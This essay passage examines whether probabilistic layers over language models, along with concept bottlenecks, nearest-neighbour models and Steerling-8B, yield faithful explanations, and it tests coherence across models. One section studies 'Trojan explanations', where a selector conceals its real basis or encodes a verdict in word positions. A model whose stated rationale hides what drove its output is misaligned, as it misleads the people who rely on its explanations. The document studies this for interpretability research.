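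One assumption they discuss is what it means for something to be absent. Leave-one-out deletes a variant, but we could instead keep it and change its probabilities. If the model had given "animals" 0.20 and "people" 0.70 after "rabbit hut", then "people" would have won by 0.4625 to 0.4375. So the answer depended on the probabilities the model gave after "rabbit hut", even though deleting that variant would not have changed it. Changing the probabilities after "cat cottage" could have lowered the lead of "animals" by at most 0.175, which would not have been enough to change the answer.

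Logic offers a further way to define a reason. A sufficient reason is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, use an invented admissions rule based on five yes-or-no facts about an applicant. One applicant, Luna, has applied before and grew up in a rich town. Luna also did well enough in the exam to pass, got good grades and has had a job. The rule admits Luna, and there are four sufficient reasons for this:

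- passing the exam, good grades and the rich hometown
- passing the exam, work experience and the rich hometown
- passing the exam, not being a first-time applicant and the rich hometown
- good grades, work experience and the rich hometown

Even though this rule is fully known, there are four reasons for its decision about Luna. In larger cases, the number of reasons can grow exponentially. The list is still informative because the rich hometown appears in every reason, and the rule would have rejected Luna without it.

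The mixture has two sufficient reasons for its answer, rabbit cottage and rabbit hut. If either is on the list, the mixture predicts "animals" whichever other variants are there. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) also describes contrastive reasons, which are sets of features that change the prediction when altered. If altering a variant means deleting it, the smallest contrastive reason here is the two rabbit variants together. The arithmetic doesn't determine which of these is *the* reason for the answer, so a reader who wants a single reason has to choose.

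### The weights are part of the reason

So far all four variants have counted equally. In ThinkSum's benchmark formula they only appear to, because it scores whole sentences, substituted phrase included:

p(sentence) = p(phrase) × p(rest | phrase)

Each variant therefore counts in proportion to how probable its phrase is. Suppose these proportions are 0.70 for "cat cottage", 0.15 for "cat hut", 0.10 for "rabbit cottage" and 0.05 for "rabbit hut". Then

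animals: 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.55 + 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.405

people: 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.35 + 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.4975

Now "people" wins because "cat cottage" has most of the weight, although the model's eight probabilities haven't changed. Someone who saw only those probabilities couldn't explain the answer, since three of the four variants favour "animals". A phrase's weight mostly reflects how often people write it, which has little to do with what "binne" and "bam" mean. If the other three variants shared the remaining weight equally, "people" would win whenever "cat cottage" had more than about 62%.

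ThinkSum's formula also divides each result by the option's probability with the invented words left in. GPT-2 XL's direct probabilities in the published example, 0.44 for "animals" and 0.55 for "people", can stand in for these. The scores are then 0.405 / 0.44 = 0.920 for "animals" and 0.4975 / 0.55 = 0.905 for "people", so "animals" again has the higher score.

The answer is the same as with equal weights, but it now depends on more of the variants. Cat cottage contributes −0.286 to the new lead of 0.016, cat hut 0.092, rabbit cottage 0.123 and rabbit hut 0.088. Removing any one of the last three would change the answer to "people", whereas with equal weights removing any single variant would not have changed it.

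Some of the counterfactuals are also peculiar. If the direct probability of "people" had been slightly lower, 0.54 instead of 0.55, its score would have risen to 0.921 and the layer would have chosen it. This happens because the division is meant to discount answers that are probable anyway. The formula applies the same discount whether an answer is probable because its wording is common or because the model has good grounds for it. The counterfactual accurately describes the calculation, but many readers would not accept it as a reason to believe the answer.

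### Multiplying the same numbers

ThinkSum multiplies probabilities where an answer has to fit every prompt. For the four variants, this gives

animals: 0.30 × 0.55 × 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.098

people: 0.60 × 0.35 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.0042

"Animals" again scores higher, by a factor of about 23, compared with less than 2 for the equally weighted average. If we rescale the two answers so that they add up to 100%, "animals" gets 66% from the average and 96% from the product. A reader who takes the percentage as a degree of confidence will draw very different conclusions from the same eight probabilities, depending on whether the designer chose the average or the product.

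In a product, no variant supplies a share of the total, so there are no responsibilities. Instead, each variant multiplies the odds of "animals" against "people": cat cottage by 0.5, cat hut by 1.57, rabbit cottage by 3.5 and rabbit hut by 8.5. These factors are as exact as the contributions to the lead, and they also show that the answer depends on "rabbit". Without the two rabbit variants, the odds are 0.5 × 1.57 = 0.79, and "people" wins.

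Researchers who study how to combine experts' forecasts call the two formulas linear and logarithmic pooling. Logarithmic pooling uses the geometric mean, which ranks the answers in the same order as the product. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that any member of a logarithmic pool with some weight can veto an outcome by giving it a probability of zero, while a linear pool allows no veto. A very low probability has nearly the same effect. For example, if the model had given "animals" only 0.001 after "rabbit hut", "people" would have won under the product but not under the average.

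This makes some explanations of a product very short, because if one variant ruled an answer out, the reader needs to look only at that variant. An average is easier to check in a different way. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that under linear pooling, the combined probability of an outcome depends only on the probabilities that the experts gave to that outcome. A reader can therefore check the average's 0.60 for "animals" from one column of the table, but needs the "people" column too to check the product's 96%.

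A reader can reproduce an answer only if the record includes the variants, their probabilities, the weights, the formula, and any numbers the formula divides by. If the record includes all of these, the first premise holds, and anyone can recalculate the answer exactly and work out what it would have been with other weights or without a particular word. Running the whole method again may still give a different answer, because the model may write different example words the second time.

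### Using the record to contest an answer

A person might also want to challenge an answer. Lipton suggests that an explanation is useful for this if it presents clear reasoning based on falsifiable claims and offers a way to change the decision if those claims are false. A mixture partly meets this standard. A reader could object that a cottage is a poor example of a "bam" because it is normally a home for people. Removing it gives 0.70 for "animals" and 0.225 for "people", so the answer doesn't change. A reader could also object to the phrase weights, which might change the answer.

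The individual probabilities are harder to challenge. Someone who thinks 0.60 is too high for "people" after "cat cottage" can overwrite it, but the record contains no reasoning behind the number to dispute.

Striking out "cottage" corrects one answer. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) covers systems that combine language models with formal arguments so that users can correct them, and what it calls global contestability, where users challenge the general model as well. The equivalent for a mixture would be to change the rule for all future questions, for instance by giving every variant equal weight, which is easy in a layer because the rule is a line of code.

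European law has a test for explanations of this kind, at least for automated decisions about people. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). SCL's legal news report, *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, adds that merely communicating an algorithm is not enough, but that telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result could be appropriate. The court also considered a detailed description of every step insufficient.

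By this standard, even the full table and formula of a mixture would not count as an explanation. The sentence about "rabbit" comes closer, but the court had in mind variations in a person's own data, and "rabbit" is a word that a program put on a list. Wachter and colleagues distinguish three things an explanation can help people do: understand a decision, contest it, and find out what they could change to get a better one. Counterfactuals about the inside of a layer can help with the first two but rarely with the third, because the person has no control over the substitutions.

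Wachter and colleagues also stress that counterfactual explanations do not require access to a system's internal logic. A loan applicant could learn from an otherwise opaque system that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. Anyone can likewise get counterfactuals from a language model without a layer by changing a detail of the question and asking again. So supporting counterfactuals does not by itself make a mixture more interpretable than a single completion. The layer adds counterfactuals about its intermediate steps, and many of these counterfactuals need no further calls to the model.

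### Mixtures with hundreds of components

Few mixtures are easier to read than the four-component example. The published binne bam example has 100 probabilities, and the book problem sums over up to 3,125 assignments. A computer can still do the arithmetic exactly and instantly at this size, but a person can no longer take it in. Lipton makes the same point about models in general: a long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network, so no type of model is interpretable in itself.

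Individual components also stop being useful as reasons for the answer. In a mixture of 500 equally weighted variants, each can contribute at most 0.002 to the lead. A reader would have to remove at least 144 of them to overturn a lead of 0.2875, so no short list of variants can explain the answer.

Grouping the variants gives a reader fewer numbers to examine, but different groupings can suggest different explanations. If the 500 variants came from 25 animals and 20 dwellings, a reader could look at 45 subtotals, one for each word. In the small mixture, grouping by animal gives contributions to the lead of −0.025 for "cat" and 0.3125 for "rabbit", so "rabbit" accounts for more than the whole lead. Grouping by dwelling gives 0.05 for "cottage" and 0.2375 for "hut", so "hut" accounts for 83% of it. Both summaries are exact, but a reader who saw only the second would probably conclude, wrongly,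 that the answer depended on "hut".

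## What stays hidden inside each call to the model

In the small binne bam mixture, "rabbit hut" accounted for about two thirds of the lead "animals" had over "people", because the model gave "animals" a probability of 0.85 after that phrase. The record includes the 0.85, but not why the model gave that number instead of 0.40, or why it proposed "rabbit", a word the answer depended on. These gaps matter for the second premise, that each quantity in the record is labeled accurately.

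### An explanation made of unexplained parts

The objection is that this kind of explanation leads to a regress. Explaining the answer by the results of four calls replaces one opaque result with four, and asking the model to explain the 0.85 would only add a fifth opaque result.

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument about classifiers with two parts. One neural network, the selector, picks some words from a text, and a second network classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers often treat the chosen words, called the rationale, as the explanation. Zheng and colleagues reply that if we don't understand why the selector chose those words, accepting them at face value is no different from accepting a black box's prediction. They compare the rationale to the second-to-last layer of an image classifier, which is also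 a compact summary and often looks neatly organised. Few people would call that layer an explanation, because a black box produced it.

In the published "binne bam" example, GPT-3's five examples of a "binne" are all animals that people keep, although the definition also covers bears and wolves. This may well have helped "animals" become the chosen answer, since people build shelters for rabbits and not for wolves. The record doesn't show why GPT-3 listed only animals that people keep.

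The reply to the objection is that several small opaque steps are easier to deal with than one large one. A reader can check a short call by itself, for example by replacing "rabbit" with "hamster" and seeing whether the probability stays about the same. The record also helps locate errors. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, give this as a reason to want rationales, because a developer can see whether a model looked at the wrong part of a text or drew the wrong conclusion from the right part, and the two faults need different repairs.

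Finally, the formula limits how far a single call can shift the lead. In a mixture of 25 equally weighted variants, each call contributes between −0.04 and 0.04, so whatever happens inside one call can change the lead by at most 0.08.

This reply is more convincing when a reader can check the steps. In the book problem, a reader can compare each formula with its clue, but nobody knows the correct probability of "animals" after "A rabbit hut is a place for".

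The limit on damage also depends on the calls making independent errors. A model might overrate "people" after every kind of dwelling, because most text about dwellings is about people's homes. All 25 variants would share that bias, and averaging would not remove it. The calls that propose words have even more influence. Replacing one word on a five-word list would change five of the 25 variants and could move the lead by as much as 0.40, and replacing a whole list could change every variant. The record contains only a list of words for these calls, even though they have the most influence over the answer.

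### How a choice of evidence can carry the answer

Worse, an intermediate step may pass on information that its label does not describe, which is called leakage. Classifiers that work from rationales seem safe from this, because the second network receives only the words chosen as the rationale. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, researchers accept a rationale as faithful if it was provably the classifier's only input.

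Zheng and colleagues describe a system that meets this standard without explaining its predictions. The selector runs an ordinary black-box classifier on the whole film review, then picks the first word of the review if the prediction is positive, or the first two words if it is negative. The second network only has to count the words to recover the prediction. It can be as accurate as the black box with those words as its only input, but what the words say has nothing to do with the prediction.

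That trick would be easy to spot, so Zheng and colleagues add a version in which the selector picks the three most positive or most negative words, depending on the black box's prediction. The rationale then looks sensible, but the black box still determines the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg call a rationale that conveys its information in a way the reader doesn't expect a "Trojan explanation". To see whether real systems might contain them, they trained another network to predict a system's decisions from only the positions of the words in its rationale. On IMDB film reviews, where guessing would be right half the time, the network was right 69% of the time for a system whose parts were trained jointly and 54% for one whose parts were trained separately. On AG News, where guessing among the four categories would be right 25% of the time, it was right 41% and 42% of the time for two jointly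 trained systems and 35% for the separately trained one.

This does not prove that the classifiers used the positions. Some of the pattern could have another cause, for instance if the verdict in negative reviews tends to come at the end. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude only that nothing in the design prevents such a code. Separate training reduced the signal on these two datasets but did not remove it. On two of their other datasets, the separately trained system had the stronger signal.

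A selector's output can also conceal the basis for a prediction without any code. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a film review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short". The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it labels this one negative. But its designers trained it to imitate rationales written by people, who would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason, so it passes "disappointed" to the classifier, which returns "negative". A reader would think the model had simply misread "disappointed", although replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have changed the prediction.

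Rationales can be hard to predict even when nothing suggests a hidden verdict. Zheng and colleagues replaced single words in film reviews with synonyms, and human judges found that 91 of 100 such changes kept the sentiment. When the system's prediction also stayed the same, the rationale still changed in 34% of cases for one system and 23% for another. In the first system, which was more accurate, about 70% of the changes in selection affected words other than the replaced word. Graduate students who knew machine learning saw ten real examples, then tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, where guessing would give 40.

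Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the model first decides from the full text. A selector then looks for words that support this decision, and a final step verifies that the model makes the same decision from those words alone. This guarantees that the words support the decision, but not that they are all the model relied on. Zheng and colleagues disagree and want the rationale to come before the prediction.

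### Numbers that contain more than their labels

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, resemble a probabilistic layer more closely. A network first scores concepts that people have named, such as whether a bird in a photo has black wings. A second step then predicts the species from these scores, using a weighted sum in the original version. A user can overwrite a wrong score and see how the prediction changes. The scores are usually "soft", meaning numbers such as 0.73 rather than yes or no.

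*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which soft concept scores carried information that correct concept labels would not have. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. The only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the data contained no fours or fives. The correct labels would have been "no" and "no" for every image, so a prediction based on them would have been a guess, with 50% accuracy. The researchers first trained the concept scorer without reference to the odd-or-even task. A second network, trained for that task on the two scores, reached 69% accuracy.

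A score for "is a 4" depends on how closely the image resembles a 4, and a 9 probably resembles a 4 more than a 0 does. The score therefore also roughly measures the digit's shape, and the second network learned to use that information.

Another experiment of theirs used three independent yes-or-no concepts, with the task of telling whether at least two were true. They gave the model only two of them. Performance here is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. With yes-or-no labels, the best possible AUC is easy to work out. Half of the positive cases have both known concepts true and half have one. Half of the negative cases have neither true and half have one. A positive and a negative case therefore tie a quarter of the time, which gives

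AUC = 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875

A network trained on the correct labels reached exactly this value. The concept bottleneck model, with both steps trained together on soft scores, reached 0.999. This was possible only because the two scores also contained information about the third concept. Each score alone predicted that concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 would mean no information.

Rounding the scores to yes or no reduces leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used datasets with deliberately uninformative concepts. Unrounded scores gave high accuracy, while rounded ones gave about 50%. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even rounded scores can leak information when there are enough of them, because many yes-or-no answers together can describe an image quite well.

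Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez write in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training the second step on soft scores improves its predictions, but the resulting leakage corrupts the concept scores and makes it harder to intervene on them. One cause of leakage they name is a set of concepts too small for the task.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) takes this last point further, arguing that named concepts almost never cover everything a task needs, so a model without leakage has to be inaccurate. In a bird species recognition test with 22 concepts, a model designed to prevent leakage was right 47.6% of the time. Another model had 500 extra unlabelled units and was trained with an added penalty for errors made when all the concepts were set to their true values. It was right 73.3% of the time, scored the named concepts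 almost as well, and responded better to corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five units with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two models had 4.31 of the five in common, compared with 4.45 for two copies of the leak-free model with different random starts.

This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to ruin the named concepts, but weaker evidence that those concepts explain the predictions, because 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. Accuracy was nearly 26 percentage points higher with the unnamed information, so a user of the more accurate model has at best a partial explanation. Still, it seems better to keep that information in separate units, where a reader can see how much a prediction depends on it, than to mix it into a score labelled "black wings".

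### Which leaks can affect proposed words

These experiments all used networks trained for a task. ThinkSum uses a language model without further training and combines its outputs with a fixed formula, so only some of the findings apply to it.

The secret codes do not seem to be a problem for the binne bam mixture. A code only works if something can decode it, and in the experiments a second network learned to use whatever helped. ThinkSum scores each substituted sentence in a separate call, without the rest of the list, and averaging the scores ignores their order. If GPT-3 had hidden a message in the order of its examples, no later step could have used it. The 69% result also does not carry over to a plain average, because an average can't learn that a slightly higher number means "odd". It could carry over to a layer with weights or a classifier trained on the model's probabilities. ThinkSum's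 latent class model is in between, because it fits its two classes to the scores without using the right answers. Its classes might still reflect something like how common the words are rather than which facts are true of them.

The "Iran" example, however, does apply here. It requires only that the step which chooses the evidence can also arrive at an answer. Suppose a designer included the whole question when asking for examples of a "binne". A model that favoured "people" might list cats and dogs, which live in people's homes, and one that favoured "animals" might list rabbits and ferrets. Both lists fit the definition, and in both cases the average would confirm the answer the model already favoured. With 100 furry animals to choose from, there are about 75 million possible lists of five, which leaves ample scope for this kind of selection.

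ThinkSum avoids the problem in this task. Ozturkler and colleagues suggest prompts like "A bam is a simple dwelling. Examples: 1.", which contain the definition but neither the question nor the answer options. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote that a rationale could serve as a genuine summary if the selector had no access to the final task, but that no system at the time met this condition. The prompt for examples meets it. The list may still be narrower than the definition, as with the five animals that people keep, but the model can't have tailored it to an answer.

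Designers can therefore take the fairly easy precaution of keeping the question out of any call that proposes words. If a task makes that impossible, they can repeat the call with different answer options and see whether the proposals change.

The scores can still reflect more than a reader assumes. A reader who takes the 0.85 as a measure of how well rabbit huts suit animals misses the influence of common phrases and of the word "animals" itself. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. Changing the variable has exactly the effect that the arithmetic predicts, even though the label omits gender.

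### Training examples as components

The labels on a mixture's components could hardly be wrong if the components were pieces of real text, as they are in the nearest-neighbour language model from *Generalization through Memorization* (2019). The paper notes that researchers had built similar systems for images, mainly to make them more interpretable and harder to attack.

The method first runs a trained language model over a large collection of text, which can be its own training data. For every position, it stores the model's internal encoding of the preceding text together with the token that came next. To predict a new token, it encodes the current text, finds the k stored encodings closest to it, and gives each stored token a weight that shrinks with distance:

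p_kNN(y | x) ∝ Σ exp(−d_i), over the neighbours i whose next token is y

It then mixes this with the model's ordinary prediction:

p(y | x) = (1 − λ) × p_LM(y | x) + λ × p_kNN(y | x)

Suppose λ is 0.25, the ordinary model gives "Edinburgh" a probability of 0.60, and the neighbours give it 0.90. The combined probability is 0.45 + 0.225 = 0.675, and a third of it comes from the neighbours. A reader can divide that third among individual passages and look each one up.

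A nearest neighbor language model predicts text better than the ordinary model, even when it retrieves only from the ordinary model's training text. The obvious explanation is that it retrieves relevant examples. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, tested this with a store of nearly 150 million entries and 1,024 neighbours per prediction. The method lowered perplexity, an error measure for next-token prediction, from 21.75 to 19.17.

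They then removed the store and added a second output layer to the model, which read its internal state at the same point the retrieval had used. This recovered about 55% of the improvement, so more than half of the benefit seems to come from combining two readings of the model's state.

Xu and colleagues also found that the usual fast search, which sometimes misses the true nearest neighbours and only approximates their distances, worked better than exact search, which gave a perplexity of 19.74. They suspect that the imprecision prevents overfitting. Mixing in a model they had deliberately overfitted to the training text did not help, which counts against plain memorisation as the explanation. Retrieval did contribute something, since a larger store kept improving results and none of their substitutes matched the full method.

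These findings are about average improvement and don't change the arithmetic of any single prediction. If a passage supplied 5% of the probability of "Edinburgh", that figure is still correct. But it would be wrong to conclude that the method works because it finds the right precedents, since somewhat wrong ones work better. The passages also leave much of the prediction unexplained. In the standard setting, λ was about 0.27, so the ordinary model had about 73% of the weight. The same model produced the encodings that determine which passages count as close, so a reader can see that a passage was close but can't see the reason, which is inside the network.

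### Building the decomposition into the model

Madsen and colleagues, a team at Guide Labs, take another approach and train a language model whose own predictions break down into named parts. Their Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters. Just before the final step, a conventional model has an internal state h, a long list of numbers from which it calculates a score for every possible token. Steerling splits this state into three parts:

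h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

The named part is a sum over a library of 33,732 concepts, each with a learned direction and a strength between 0 and 1. The unnamed part has the same form but uses about three times as many concepts, which the model develops by itself. The residual is whatever remains. Since the final step is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. For example, the token "goal" might score 9.0, with 5.0 from a football concept, 2.5 from unnamed concepts and 1.5 from the residual. The difference between two tokens' scores is the logarithm of their odds, so each contribution multiplies the odds by a factor, as variants do in ThinkSum's products.

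To get labelled data for the named concepts, the team used language models to tag text, grouped the tags into concepts, and trained an annotator to mark those concepts in about 11 billion passages. While training the model, they often replaced its own concept strengths with the correct labels to discourage leakage, and phased this out towards the end.

The first stage of training took about 161,000 GPU-hours. The extra components make up about 4% of the model's parameters. The team trained smaller models with and without them, over a thousandfold range of computation. The models with the extra components performed slightly worse, and the gap did not grow with scale. Steerling averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, all trained with at least twice the computation, averaged between 48.2 and 67.3. None of these models is close to the best models of 2026, so whether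 the approach works at that level is still unknown.

The exact sum satisfies the first premise, as a mixture does. The tests of the labels gave mixed results:

- **Coverage.** Concepts accounted for 88% of the size of the contributions to token scores, but this figure combines named and unnamed concepts. The team could have reached 100% by dropping the residual, and kept it because the model performed much worse without it.
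- **Names.** In a blind test, people rated how well names fitted lists of words typical of a concept. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts at most 2.72. The words came from the annotated text, so this tests the library and not what the model does with it.
- **Tokens.** A language model judged whether the tokens that each concept promotes match its name, and gave an average of 3.77 out of 5.
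- **Interventions.** If a concept means what its name says, strengthening it should produce text about that subject. After the first stage of training this often failed. Roughly a third of the concepts, among the less frequent ones, never became active however strongly the team pushed them. The team's explanation is that the model had never met such interventions in training. A second stage of training, which included some, raised the score for the presence of the intended concept from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

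The intervention test is the most informative of these because it checks a label against the model's behaviour. ThinkSum's mixture has no equivalent test, although a reader can change a substituted word and see whether the prediction changes.

The regress objection still applies to Steerling. An ordinary network computes the strength of the football concept, and the decomposition doesn't explain why that strength is high. Madsen and colleagues accept this, and promise to answer particular questions about an output, not to explain every part of the model. Their method has to be part of training, so someone who can only send prompts to a closed model can't use it. They recommend including it from the start, and expect weaker guarantees if it is added to an existing model.

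## Whether the layer describes the model's own answer

Steerling calculates its answers from its named parts, so describing those parts also describes what the model does. With a layer outside an ordinary model, the record explains the pipeline answer, which a script calculates from several calls to the model. That record isn't guaranteed to explain the direct answer, which the model gives in a single call, without the script, when someone asks it the question.

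In the published binne bam example, GPT-2 XL's direct answer was "people" and the mixture's was "animals". ThinkSum was worth using because it changed the answer, but that also means a reader could study all 25 variants and still not know why the direct answer was "people".

How much this matters depends on which answer the reader cares about. If a company makes its decisions with the pipeline, its customers need an account of the pipeline's answer, and the third premise holds. But for someone who wants to know why a chatbot gave a certain answer, or how it would respond to a similar question, the layer is only a hypothesis about the model. The same is true of PRISM, a method that reconstructs a model's estimate from named factors.

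### Checking the layer against the direct answer

The law of total probability, the formula for summing over a latent variable, also provides a test of this hypothesis. If the layer describes the model's direct answer, the probability the model gives when asked directly should equal the layer's weighted average. In the garage example, that average was 0.42 for "yes", with a probability of 0.9 under the animal reading of "bat" (weight 0.4) and 0.1 under the wooden one (weight 0.6). Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 when asked directly whether to leave the door open.

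The four numbers used to compute the average are inconsistent with the direct answer of 0.70, so the layer does not describe that answer. The mismatch doesn't show which number is wrong. The weights may be wrong, since a weight of 0.75 on the animal reading would give 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Alternatively, the model may give different probabilities for "yes" when the meaning is spelled out, the list may omit a meaning, or the direct call may not involve anything like a choice between meanings.

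If the direct probability were 0.95, the weights alone couldn't explain the mismatch, because a weighted average of 0.9 and 0.1 can't exceed 0.9. The fault would have to lie in the two conditional probabilities, the list of meanings, or the idea that the model's answer is such an average.

Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. Suppose the direct answer is 0.42, and someone splits the question by time of day instead. If day and night are equally likely and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.50 by day and 0.34 by night, the average is also 0.42. A perfectly consistent model would pass the test for every latent variable, so passing can't show which of them, if any, the network uses. Passing does show that the layer reproduces the direct answer, which any description of that answer should at least do.

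The test also requires both quantities being compared to be probabilities of the same event. ThinkSum's benchmark scores don't qualify because the formula divides them by another probability.

### Seven models and a hidden variable

Potash (2026) ran this test on seven recent models in *Latent Coherence*. One item is about whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Three sources have reported on it, and the prompt includes each one's track record. A careful source is right 85% of the time and a careless one 55%, but the prompt doesn't label them as careful or careless. The latent variable is whether one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful.

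Potash put five questions to the model in separate calls, so that no answer could influence another. One was the direct question about the plant. Two were about the probability that the newspaper is careful and the probability that it is careless. The last two asked about the plant again, on the supposition that a completely reliable check had shown the newspaper to be careful, or careless. The correct answers satisfy the law:

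0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Other items describe a pump with one of three possible faults and include an inspection log. Others present a claim with several linked parts that different sources have confirmed or denied. These claims come from HoVer, a set of fact-checking questions, but use invented names so that a model can't answer from memory. Some items state every probability, and others use only phrases such as "usually" or "most sources are careful".

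The measure of incoherence is the gap, in log-odds, between the model's direct answer and its own weighted average. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. In the invented example, the gap between 0.70 and 0.42 is 1.17.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer | Weighted average closer to the truth than direct answer |
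|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 400 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 500 | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 16,900 | 40% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 7,200 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 4,400 | 49% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 6,700 | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 1,100 | 44% |

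The largest average gap for any model is about 4.5 times the smallest. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the average gap is less than two percentage points, so a layer would closely reproduce their direct answers on these tasks.

A gap can arise because a model's answers change with the wording of a question. To separate this from real inconsistency, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings and estimated the persistent gap, which is what remains after removing the variation between wordings. GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but GLM's mostly scatters around zero, and averaging several calls would shrink it. Much of Gemini's remains when the wording changes. The persistent gap gives extra weight to large discrepancies, so it exceeds the average gap for DeepSeek, which is almost exact on most items but consistently wrong on a few.

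The persistent gaps are mostly specific to individual questions. Haiku's direct answers tend to be somewhat above its weighted averages and Gemini's somewhat below, but these overall tendencies explain little of the total gap for any model with a clearly persistent one. A fixed correction therefore wouldn't remove the gaps, and someone who found a good match on ten questions couldn't assume one on the eleventh.

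Longer reasoning does not seem to make a model more coherent. The two most coherent models wrote the least reasoning text. That comparison involves models from different companies, so Potash also compared the three wordings of the same question within each model. None of the seven models was more or less coherent under the wording that led to more reasoning.

The gap depended heavily on the type of question. On pump and newspaper items that state every probability, no model had an average gap above 0.055. A model that reasons before it answers can do these calculations in its own text. On linked claims with only verbal descriptions, the gap reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. These claims are closer to the questions someone would want a layer for.

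A large gap is a warning that an answer may be wrong. When the gap was above 0.5, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was at most 0.1. Part of this difference is automatic, because two different answers to the same question can't both be right. The warning is still useful, because calculating the gap doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

Users cannot tell from the gap which of the two answers to trust. When the gap was above 0.5, the weighted average was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but 28% of the time for Haiku. Over all items, the weighted average was closer less than half the time for every model, and its mean error was higher than the direct answer's for four of the seven. With those four, a user who switched to the weighted average to get an explanation would lose a little accuracy.

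Another set of items gives a rare view of what a direct answer was based on. One of these describes 300 batteries from an older and a newer production line, some charged slowly and some fast. The question is how many would keep most of their capacity if all of them were charged slowly. The production line affects both the charging method and the result, so the correct calculation takes the success rate of slow charging on each line and weights it by the line's share of all batteries:

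0.54 × 0.791 + 0.46 × 0.386 = 0.605

In separate calls, DeepSeek gave every number on the left correctly, but its direct answer was 0.6735, the success rate among the batteries that had in fact been charged slowly (132 out of 196). A layer built from those separate answers would have given the right result and a sound explanation, but that explanation would have been a false account of DeepSeek's direct answer. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging. Each model got the other half of the item right, and such mistakes were rare on the battery items.

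These results come from 90 items, plus five about batteries, and the persistent gaps are based on a subset of them. The intervals are too wide to distinguish Opus's estimate of zero from Sol's 0.08. Potash also supplied the latent variable and all its possible values, and a layer that has to generate its own substitutions could easily do worse.

### Other tests of coherence

The earlier evidence is from models that are now old. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They combined the answers into expressions that must equal zero for consistent probabilities, for instance:

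P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

All four models deviated from zero in a pattern known from experiments with people. Expressions with more plus signs than minus signs came out too high, and the deviation grew with the imbalance. A pull towards the middle of the scale would produce this pattern. For example, underlying probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7 are consistent because 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.7 = 0. But if each stated value is 0.8 times the underlying one plus 0.1, the stated values are 0.50, 0.26 and 0.66, and the expression equals 0.10. Zhu and Griffiths propose that the models, like people, combine limited evidence about each event with a prior expectation, which pulls their stated probabilities towards the middle.

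The larger models deviated less, though none was fully coherent. A systematic deviation like this would be fairly easy to correct. The gaps in Potash's newer models are smaller in the best cases but follow no common pattern.

A model that gives an incoherent set of answers may still be capable of coherent ones. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply psychologists' distinction between competence and performance, and point out that a failure may reflect the phrasing of the question. This distinction does little to help a probabilistic layer, which has to work with the answers the model actually gives to the layer's prompts.

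Models also follow some rules much better than others. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) gave five models two sets of English questions. One set tested whether a model ever rated two things happening together as more probable than one of them alone. The error rate was 0% for three models, 5% for another and 10% for the last. In the other set, each version of a scenario contained stronger evidence than the one before, so the stated probability should have moved steadily in one direction. It moved the wrong way in 27.8% to 33.3% of cases, depending on the model.

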